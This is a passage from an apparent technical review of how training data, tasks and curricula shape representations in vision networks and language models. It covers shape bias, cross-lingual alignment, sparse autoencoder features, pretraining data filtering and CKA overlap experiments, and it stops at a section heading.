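Hermann and colleagues suggest that people and networks classify differently mainly because they see different data. People see objects in dim light, in fog and from many distances, and they never see the world through random crops. Evidence from children can be read the same way. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes how children start to extend a new word to objects of the same shape at about the age of two. One explanation is that they have noticed that shape is a reliable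 guide to what things are called.

But this evidence doesn't show whether people's preference for shape is learned or built in, since no experimenter can raise a child on different images. A more direct test would teach adults new categories that texture predicts better than shape. If people simply learn to use whichever feature best predicts the category, they should come to use texture. If they kept using shape, that would be evidence against this explanation and for a preference that new data does not easily change. It would also mean that a network could match the human score for a different reason. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, therefore propose checking whether people and networks make mistakes on the same images, as well as whether their average scores match.

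### How the test affects the score

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the background behind the cat in elephant skin is also elephant skin. Tartaglini and colleagues gradually replaced this background with white. They also compared representations directly instead of using the 16 categories. For each conflict image, they took a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture, and checked which of the two had a vector more similar to the conflict image's in the network's second-to-last layer.

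With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched images by shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it matched them by shape slightly more often than by texture. Vision transformers, including CLIP, and a network trained on head-camera video from one child matched by shape 70–80% of the time. Shape matches still outnumbered texture matches when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions.

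Some of this preference exists before training, since ResNet-50s with random weights also favoured shape. The images that matched in shape had exactly the same outline, taken from the same photograph, so even an untrained network represents them similarly. With novel shapes and textures, trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones, so training also contributed.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found another problem with how the original study tested people. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to look for outlines. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead, and removed one cue at a time rather than setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture, and 83% when the image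 was cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that these networks rely mostly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel.

The comparison between cues is uneven, however. By the paper's own measurements, a filter much like the one it used leaves about half of an image's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of its shape. A network usually loses more accuracy when more of a cue is removed. The comparison between two ResNet-50s is safer because both were tested on the same shuffled images. The one trained with a modern recipe, including stronger augmentation and longer training, kept 62%, compared with 28% for the other, so the architecture does not force a network to depend on local shape.

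In tests across different fields, models trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture. One would expect this if networks adopt the cues that are useful in their training data, though the test images also differed between fields.

The formula also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers give the same shape bias as 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers a network can choose from. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When Kim and colleagues limited the same networks to the categories in the test, they averaged 20% and 30% on the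 same images, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. People had trouble with the images too, mostly agreeing with one another about the shapes but often disagreeing about the textures.

Kim and colleagues offer a replacement benchmark of 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape (such as an hourglass) and half by texture (such as brain coral). It scores shape and texture separately, according to how high the correct label ranks among all the network's answers. A standard ResNet-50 shows almost no preference on this benchmark, with a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the earlier one. Because no image sets shape against texture, the benchmark measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which cue it favours when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also judged the benchmark partly by whether its results matched their expectations about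 each training method, so that match is weak support for it.

The absolute level of texture bias is therefore uncertain, and so is any claim that a network "sees" textures where people see shapes. The retraining results are more reliable because they compare networks on the same test. In the augmentation experiments, Hermann and colleagues also reported shape and texture answers separately, which avoids the ratio's main fault.

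### Vision-language models

Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on many of these models, including GPT-4V and an early Gemini, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). When the models had to choose a category, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans.

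Much of the models' shape bias seems to come from the image network. Eight of the models used the same one, from CLIP, and all eight scored within about 4 points of it. But Gavrikov and colleagues also raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question, with little change in accuracy. The prompt cannot add visual information, so information about both shape and texture must have reached the language model.

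Comparing these models with ResNet-50 can't show why they favour shape more, because they differ from it in data, architecture and training objective. The fine-tuning experiments of Tu and colleagues suggest that the objective plays a part in CLIP's preference for shape. The measured preference also depends on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION. They found a clear preference for shape in all three on the benchmark they built, but no consistent preference on the cue-conflict images.

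Large models do much worse when the shape comes only from how a scene is arranged, such as buildings and trees that together form the outline of an animal. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15% of such images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, even though the prompt asked them to look for it. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores may not describe current systems.

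### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast. Lu and colleagues asked whether networks would rely more on shape if they were first trained on images like this. They used decades of measurements on people to work out how sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity develop between birth and the age of 25. They degraded each training image to match the network's simulated age, which in one version advanced two months with every pass through the data. They simulated weak contrast sensitivity by splitting each image into waves of different widths and deleting the faint ones. All tests used normal, sharp images.

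A ResNet-50 trained normally on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 0.34. With the infant schedule it reached 0.70, 0.83 or 0.90, depending on how strong the early degradation was. The network trained with the mildest degradation was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the normally trained one (65.0% against 63.0%), while the one trained with the middle setting was about 4 points less accurate. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. Lu and colleagues chose the three settings partly for their shape bias, but on a smaller dataset, and did not retune them.

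Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but contrast had a much larger effect. In experiments that simulated one or two aspects at a time, contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts mostly trace an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly carry texture. Deleting faint patterns early in training therefore removes much of the texture signal while a network is still forming its first features.

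The infant schedule also helped with shapes hidden in scenes. A normally trained ResNet-50 named 9% of them, and one trained on stylized images named only 14%, despite its high score on the cue-conflict test. The strongest infant schedule reached 36%. Training on stylized images may therefore teach a network to ignore surface patterns without teaching it to put distant parts together, even when the network has a high shape bias.

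Other researchers have tried a similar schedule on video. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes networks that learn without labels from clips of objects. As training proceeds, the clips change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and the frames stay continuous in time.

Lu and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the levels of sharpness, colour and contrast over the course of training. The network got the same mixture of degraded and clear images overall, but no longer from worst to best. Its shape bias was clearly lower than that of the network trained in the natural order. Since the two training distributions matched, that part of the effect must come from the order of the images, which is part of the training procedure.

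## Language models trained on different corpora and languages

An image classifier's accuracy on standard photographs usually predicts its accuracy on photographs from a different distribution, and changing the training data is one of the few ways to alter that relationship. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models, using loss instead of accuracy. A language model gives every possible next token a probability $p$, and its loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

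### How one loss predicts another

Suppose a researcher saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and measures each one's loss on web text and on exam questions. (For the questions, only the loss on the correct answer counts.) Both losses fall as training goes on, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Except early in training, these curves closely follow a shifted power law, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed after studying a single architecture:

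$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}$$

Here $L_x$ is the loss on web text and $L_y$ the loss on the questions. $E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on corpus $p$ could reach on each, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the steepness and bend of the curve. With made-up values of $E_{x|p} = 2.5$, $E_{y|p} = 3$, $K = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a model with a loss of 3.5 on web text should have a loss of 4.5 on the questions. If more training lowers the first loss to 2.75, the second falls to 3.75. A corpus with less relevant material might raise $E_{y|p}$ to 3.5. With the other values unchanged, every model trained on it would then have a loss on the questions 0.5 higher for the same loss on web text.

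Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama models with up to 417 million parameters and Mamba models with up to 420 million. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The researchers trained the models on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (a cleaned crawl of the web) and a version of the Pile (a mixture of many text sources) with the copyrighted parts removed. They changed one factor at a time, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve as the old ones. They also included published models, which brought the total to over 6,000 checkpoints.

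Changing the corpus moved the curve far more than any other change. The area between the original and new curves was 0.22 when the data changed, 0.02 when the architecture, model size, context length or optimiser settings changed, and 0.01 when the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) changed. The next table compares the largest models after about 8 billion tokens of training. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, PIQA tests practical knowledge of physical objects, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

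| Training corpus | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 predicted FineWeb-Edu text about equally well, but the C4 models had lower losses on HellaSwag and PIQA and higher losses on MMLU. Architecture made almost no difference on HellaSwag and PIQA but mattered more on some other tests. For example, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu models had losses of 5.27 (Mamba) and 5.73 (Llama). The curves average over many tests, which hides differences like this one.

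Some published models with 1.7 billion parameters also fell clearly off the curve for their corpus. Unlike the other models in that comparison, they use weight tying, in which the same token vectors are used to read the input and to score the next token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. If they are right, at least one design choice can move the curve. Every model in the study was trained to predict the next token, so the effect of changing the objective was not tested.

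### Equal losses and different representations

Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise the possibility that architectures trained on the same data learn very similar representations, but leave the question open. Their loss measurements can't answer it, because a loss is an average and two models can reach the same one while making different mistakes. For example, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.25 and 0.5.

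Even if two models gave equal outputs, their representations would be guaranteed to match only up to a linear map, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less. Nielsen and colleagues also proved a similar result for losses. When each input has one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while no linear map relates their representations. Determining whether Llama and Mamba arrange sentences in the same way therefore requires comparing their activations, which loss curves do not measure.

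### Separate models for separate languages

Corpora in different languages have almost no sentences in common, so they allow a strict test of whether two models need the same text to learn similar representations. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used Goldfish, a family of small transformers each trained on a single language. Their main comparison covered nine languages, each with a 125-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 MB of text. They ran translations of the same sentences through two models at a time and compared the activations with CKA. As a control, they shuffled the sentences for one model so that no sentence lined up with its translation.

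The last-layer score, averaged over the 36 language pairs, was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to shared meaning, but a sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling breaks those matches too. Length matters less when comparing single words, where the scores were 0.38 for translations and 0.03 for shuffled words.

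English and Amharic scored 0.81 in the middle layer, close to the 0.84 for English and Tagalog, but their shuffled score was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.25. More of the apparent similarity between English and Amharic therefore does not depend on which sentences match.

Models were less similar when their languages were less alike. English and German scored 0.82, for example, and Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Across all pairs, the grammatical distance between two languages correlated at −0.64 with the similarity of their models. Pairs of models that predicted text poorly were also less similar, but grammatical distance still helped explain the scores after accounting for this. Distant languages usually also differ in script and in what people write about, so grammar may not be the cause.

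Similarity also rose with each increase in training text, from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. Between 10 and 100 MB the models also grew from 39 to 125 million parameters, so that step doesn't separate the effect of more text from that of model size. The architecture stayed the same in the other two steps. Models trained on child-scale text may therefore look less alike than larger models simply because they had less to learn from.

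To check whether the result depended on the Goldfish models' shared design, Zhou and colleagues compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The ten pairs had an average score of 0.71, against 0.18 with shuffled sentences. The English and Chinese models both use the Pythia design but scored only 0.70, while the English and Portuguese models, which have different designs, scored 0.84. Language seems to have mattered more than design here, although all five models are transformers and ten pairs are too few to be sure.

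The English models Goldfish and Pythia-160M have the same width and depth but different tokenizers, training text and training procedures. Their representations were highly similar at the first and last layers but less similar in the middle. Two models of the same language can therefore process a sentence somewhat differently and still reach similar final representations, though this comparison can't show which of the three differences is responsible.

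### Rotating one model's space onto another's

CKA ignores rotation, so a high score means that two models arrange sentences similarly but not that they use the same directions. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation (or reflection) $W$ that best turns the sentence vectors $X$ of one Goldfish model into the vectors $Y$ of another:

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\; \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2$$

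A rotation cannot stretch or bend the arrangement of vectors, so it can align the two arrangements only if they already have nearly the same shape. The researchers fitted the rotation on 80% of about 5,000 translation pairs and tested it on the rest. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2% before. A map that could stretch and shift the vectors placed them closer to their targets on average but found the correct translation less often (81.4%), perhaps because stretching distorts the angles between sentence vectors.

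They then tested whether a model could use another model's rotated activations. For example, they gave a German model the prompt "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). They replaced its activations at the word for France with rotated activations from an English model processing text about a different country, such as Japan. If the transfer works, the German model should become more likely to answer with that country's capital. This happened in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random activations and 98% when the activations about the other country came from the German model itself. Across transfers from English into German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, success rates ranged from 66% to 85%.

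Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even if the old answer is still more likely. They also chose a separate starting layer for replacing activations in each language, partly based on how well the transfer worked. The result is still good evidence that the two models represent countries in related ways, because they derived the rotation from whole sentences rather than from facts about capitals.

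The non-English corpora probably contained too little English to explain the similarity. In an automated check, English made up at most 0.1% of each non-English corpus in the main comparison.

These results fit the theory that the geometry of representations comes from co-occurrence. If the strength of association between two months depends on their distance around the year in German text, as it does in English, models trained on the two languages should learn the same circle even if their training texts share no sentences. However, all the models were transformers trained to predict the next token, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of similar statistics from the effect of a shared design and objective. Experiments that control how much training text two small language models share can test whether exact overlap matters.

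### Languages inside one multilingual model

Many studies compare languages within a single model trained on all of them. These studies hold the weights fixed and vary only the input, so they can show which parts of a learned representation several languages share, but not how a different corpus would have changed the representations.

Training one model on several languages does not guarantee a common representation. In *mOthello* (2024), small transformers learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, with the moves written in several artificial languages. Ordinary training did not produce a hidden space that was neutral between all the languages, but adding anchor tokens shared by several languages helped align their representations. This doesn't contradict the results on separate models, because Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation before comparing them. Two languages can have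 the same internal arrangement and still occupy different directions within one network.

Even after the researchers aligned the languages to make the model's representations language-neutral, what the model learned by fine-tuning in one language did not automatically carry over to the others. It did carry over when they also trained the model to answer in a common output vocabulary.

To find out what is specific to a language, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Kempf and colleagues applied to image vectors. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer vector $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from it:

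$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ gives the feature's strength.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran translations in ten languages through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average strength in the others. For most languages, one or two features in a layer stood out. To remove a feature, they replaced each activation $x$ with $x - \hat{d}\hat{d}^\top x$, where $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. Removing the top two features for a language raised the loss on that language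 much more than on the others.

The features did not separate languages perfectly. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-strongest French feature was also one of the two strongest Spanish features, and removing it affected Spanish text too. Context also changed how strongly features activated. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, it activated the Spanish feature more strongly and its own language's feature less strongly than when it appeared alone. The change was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

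Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted the language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how often each feature was active in each of 15 languages, rescaled these rates to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ of the rescaled rates $p_k$. A feature active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 15 has an entropy of $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$. After further filtering, they found 540 features specific to one language among about two million.

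That number doesn't measure how much of the model is language-specific, because the filter kept only features active on more than 10% of tokens in a language and would miss, for example, a feature for a rare French verb form. The position of the features is more informative. Features specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle ones. This fits the view that the network turns words into a representation common to many languages and later turns it back into words of a particular language.

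Some concepts carry over between languages. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Gemma 2's features to detect toxic text. Classifiers trained on English examples also worked on Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, though less well than classifiers trained on those languages.

Autoencoders have training data of their own, which complicates comparisons between models. The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on a multilingual corpus, while those for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English. An autoencoder trained on little Thai might fail to separate a Thai feature even if the language model represents it clearly.

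### Removing a topic from pretraining

Removing a topic from the corpus and retraining is a more direct test of cause than comparing languages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu and trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either dropped whole documents or replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

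A model trained on filtered data might also score poorly on a test because it has rarely seen questions in that format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this explanation on a model trained without certain biological knowledge. The researchers gave both the filtered model and an unfiltered one extra practice with the format. The filtered model still did significantly worse, so it probably lacked the knowledge.

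A model may know little about a topic and still be able to represent it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models generalised this training better than the unfiltered one. To refuse medical questions while answering others, a model must represent the two kinds of question differently, so the token-filtered models could probably still recognise medicine as a subject.

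Models trained with a topic filtered out may also keep most of what they need to learn it quickly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with almost no Rust code, then on the full corpus. At first, 17.6% of its Rust programs compiled, against 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After another 500 million tokens of mixed text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. To reach each of three levels of accuracy on Rust text, the filtered model needed only 13% to 28% as many Rust tokens as the unfiltered model. It had presumably learned much of the necessary structure from other programming languages, which also have loops, functions and types.

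Removing individual facts can have even less effect. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on Wikipedia or web text with and without the passages that supported particular facts. Removing those passages lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3.2 points for Wikipedia and 3.7 for web text. The filter may have missed some passages. But when Karkada and colleagues deleted the associations between months, the representations of the months still formed a circle, which suggests that related text can carry much of the same information.

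The measurements above test what models can predict or answer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined activations instead, and added a topic to the training data rather than removing one. They trained OLMo-1B, an open language model, on C4 with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. They then trained linear probes on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless text. Average probe accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none, and more heads reached high accuracy.

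Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on sequences with twelve features but gave it only four dimensions to represent them, so the features had to share directions. They measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped heavily with those of the others, and adding more examples of that group reduced the overlap. A language model trained on little toxic text might likewise represent toxicity along directions that it mostly uses for something else.

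Probes performed slightly better on the OLMo models trained with 4chan text, but the cause is uncertain. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so these models trained on more tokens, up to 25.7 billion instead of 20.1 billion. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text instead of 4chan text would show whether the probes improved because of the toxic content, the informal style or the extra training.

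## Experiments that vary how much training data two models share

Zhou and colleagues compared English and German models that had almost no training text in common, yet arranged translated sentences in similar ways. That result doesn't show how much more alike two models become when they share training examples. Li and colleagues, who made the images of shapes, digits and colours described earlier, tested this by training networks in pairs and controlling how many examples each pair shared.

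### From no shared examples to all of them

The experiments used three kinds of network. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it, trained on CIFAR-10. A small GPT-style transformer learned to predict text from Shakespeare or from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

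Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, task and number of training examples. The experiments varied only the dataset overlap $\alpha$, the fraction of examples the two networks had in common. For example, if each network trains on 2,000 images per class, then at $\alpha = 0.25$ both networks see the same 500 cat photographs, and the other 1,500 are different for each. For text, Li and colleagues cut each corpus into 80 equal blocks and divided the blocks between the two models.

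They then used CKA to compare the networks on new inputs like their training data and on inputs of a different kind. The latter were handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers for the image networks, and Wikipedia text for the language models. CKA rose steadily with overlap in nearly every case, on both kinds of input. The exceptions were some VAE results, which Li and colleagues attribute to the VAE being too small to learn rich representations.

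This experiment tests the effect of shared examples more than that of shared distributions. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 have no photograph in common, but they contain the same ten classes in the same proportions, with the same features occurring together, so the training distribution is the same at every value of $\alpha$, including zero. The rise in CKA measures only how much identical examples add to the similarity that a common distribution, architecture and objective already produce. A small rise would be compatible with the distribution determining almost everything about the representations.

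### Large separate samples

If the effect of shared examples comes from chance in which examples are sampled, it should shrink as the samples grow. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found that it does shrink in diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from images, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

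The researchers trained two such networks on sets of celebrity faces with no image in common, then had both generate a face from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training faces. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces also generated nearly identical images early in training, until they began to memorise their training faces.

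The agreement between networks weakens when images contain little noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the main result and then compared the directions in which two networks, each trained on 100,000 faces, would change the same image. The directions were very similar for heavy noise, but at the lowest noise level their cosine similarity was only 0.55. The two networks had thus learned much the same overall structure of a face but made small corrections differently. Both studies compare the networks' outputs, which can be similar even when their internal representations differ.

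The networks also had the same architecture, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found signs that this mattered. Near any one noisy image $y$, their denoiser behaves approximately as

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k \langle y, e_k\rangle\, e_k$$

Here each $e_k$ is a visual pattern, and $\lambda_k$ is how much of that pattern the network keeps, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. On photographs, the network kept ripples that followed outlines and filled smooth regions. The researchers then trained networks on artificial images for which the best possible denoiser needs only a few patterns, none of them ripples. The networks learned those patterns but also kept some ripples, so they performed worse than the best possible denoiser. Dropping the ripples would have fit the data better, so keeping them is evidence of an inductive bias. Two networks with different biases might agree less, even if each were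 trained on 100,000 images.

### Shared classes and shared labels

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the fraction of classes that two networks shared. At zero overlap, one network might learn cats and trucks while the other learned frogs and ships. The researchers call this fraction task overlap, but changing it also changes which kinds of example each network trains on, so the experiment comes closer than the first to varying the training distribution. The language models each trained on up to three collections of text, such as stories, computer code and Shakespeare, and shared some or all of them.

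CKA again rose with overlap in most cases. On familiar images, however, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers were *more* alike when they shared fewer classes. Li and colleagues suggest the features were more spread out at high overlap, which increased the differences between networks. This is doubtful, because CKA ignores the overall scale of a representation, and Li and colleagues judged the spread from a two-dimensional plot made by a method that does not preserve scale. A simpler possibility is that the set of test images changed with the overlap. The familiar images came from the classes both networks had learned, so if each network learned 50 classes, the comparison would cover 10 classes at an overlap of 0.2 and 40 at 0.8.

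When two networks share training classes, they also share images. Li and colleagues therefore made ColorShapeDigit800K, a dataset of shapes, digits and colours in which both networks train on the same images and only the labels differ. For an image of a red triangle and a 7, the correct label might be "triangle" for one network and "7" for the other.

| First network's labels | Second network's labels | Number of classes |
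|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Shape, digit | Shape, colour | 80 and 80 |
| Shape, digit | Digit, colour | 80 and 100 |
| Shape, colour | Digit, colour | 80 and 100 |
| Shape, digit, colour | Shape, digit, colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose from the first row to the last. All the networks classified at least 98.5% of images correctly, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the low scores in the first row. The labels must have made the difference, but the tasks also become finer down the table, so the rise could come from finer tasks rather than greater overlap. Comparing two networks that both sort by shape would help separate these explanations, because their tasks would be identical but have only eight classes. If their CKA were as high as in the last row, task overlap would be the better explanation, but Li and colleagues did not include such a pair.

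CKA is also an imperfect measure of how many features two networks share. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) simulates systems that squeeze many features into fewer dimensions. Pairs that shared only some features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the fully matching pairs were more tightly compressed. In ColorShapeDigit800K, a network that must recognise three attributes may have to fit more features into the same number of dimensions than one that must recognise only the shape.

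### What the mutual-information scores measure

To compare the three experiments, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA:

$$I = \sum_{\alpha,\,s} p(\alpha,s)\,\ln\frac{p(\alpha,s)}{p(\alpha)\,p(s)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overlap and $s$ is the CKA score, grouped into ranges for simplicity. The formula averages pointwise mutual information, the same quantity used for pairs of words. The average is zero if the overlap doesn't help predict the score, and it increases the better one predicts the other. It was 0.360 for dataset overlap, 0.566 for task overlap with the images fixed, and 0.747 when classes and images overlapped together.

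Mutual information measures how predictable the scores are, not how much they change, so it does not by itself show that a shared task matters more than shared data. Suppose every pair of networks with no overlap scores 0.80 and every pair with full overlap scores 0.81. The overlap then predicts the score perfectly, and with equal numbers of both kinds of pair the mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Now suppose instead that half of the pairs with no overlap score 0.3 and half score 0.6, while half of those with full overlap score 0.6 and half score 0.9. The average rises by 0.30 instead of 0.01, but the mutual information is only 0.35 because a score of 0.6 could come from either group.

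The direction of the change doesn't matter either, so the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers whose similarity fell as they shared more classes could have raised the combined figure of 0.747.

The three figures also come from different models and data. The one for task overlap comes only from ResNet-18 classifiers on images of shapes and digits, while the other two average over photographs and text, and over classifiers, VAEs and language models. A fairer comparison would vary both kinds of overlap on the same images and report the change in CKA. Because the two models in each pair shared an architecture, the experiments also can't show whether shared data would make a convolutional network and a transformer more alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't show how large the effects would be in today's web-trained models.

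### Different tasks about the same world

Two training sets can contain entirely different questions and still depend on the same facts. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built training sets like this from the map positions of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers learned to answer questions about the cities from data that identified each one only by a random number and never included its coordinates. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, the compass direction from one to another, and whether a city lies inside the outline formed by several others.

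Models trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. In plots of their activations, the distance task produced long threads and the angle task a flat sheet. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, excluding a line-crossing task that no model learned when trained on it alone. When Park trained models on two tasks each, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations, including those with no task in common. For models with no task in common, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, and adding a third task did not raise it further in those layers.

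One explanation is Huh and colleagues' earlier idea that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. For instance, stretching the whole map from east to west would keep the same cities inside the same outlines but change the angles. A model that only answers questions about outlines can work from a stretched map, but fewer maps work for a model that must also give angles.

Park attributes the effect to the variety of tasks and not just to the amount of data, since every model processed 42 million examples. But each task had one million distinct examples, so a one-task model trained on each example 42 times and a two-task model 21 times. Training a one-task model on two million distinct examples would separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Some of the tasks also overlap in content, because a perimeter is a sum of distances. Since every model used the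 same architecture, the result can't show that the tasks alone determine the representation.

A similar experiment with permutations gave weaker results. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to calculate properties of reordered lists of numbers. One property is the number of descents, or places where the next number is smaller, so [3, 1, 4, 2] has two. Another is the number of recoils, which are the descents of the inverse permutation. The inverse lists the position of each number, so the inverse of [3, 1, 4, 2] is [2, 4, 1, 3]. This has one descent, so the original list has one recoil.

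Average CKA between models trained on one property each was 0.138 if the properties were mathematically related in this way and 0.090 if they were not. Meng and colleagues then trained each model on four properties and varied how many of them had a related partner in the other model's set. Average CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four, and it rose consistently in only one of twelve repetitions. Models trained on four properties each, with no related pairs, were more alike than models trained on one, as Park's results would suggest, but far less alike than the city models.

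The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers compared the models. When Meng and colleagues gave one model a permutation and the other its inverse, CKA rose for the pair trained on descents and recoils. Using the transformation that matched each pair raised CKA for all eight related pairs, while a mismatched transformation gave lower scores. The two networks in a pair may therefore have learned similar calculations but applied them to different versions of the input, which an ordinary comparison would not detect.

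### The same data in a different order

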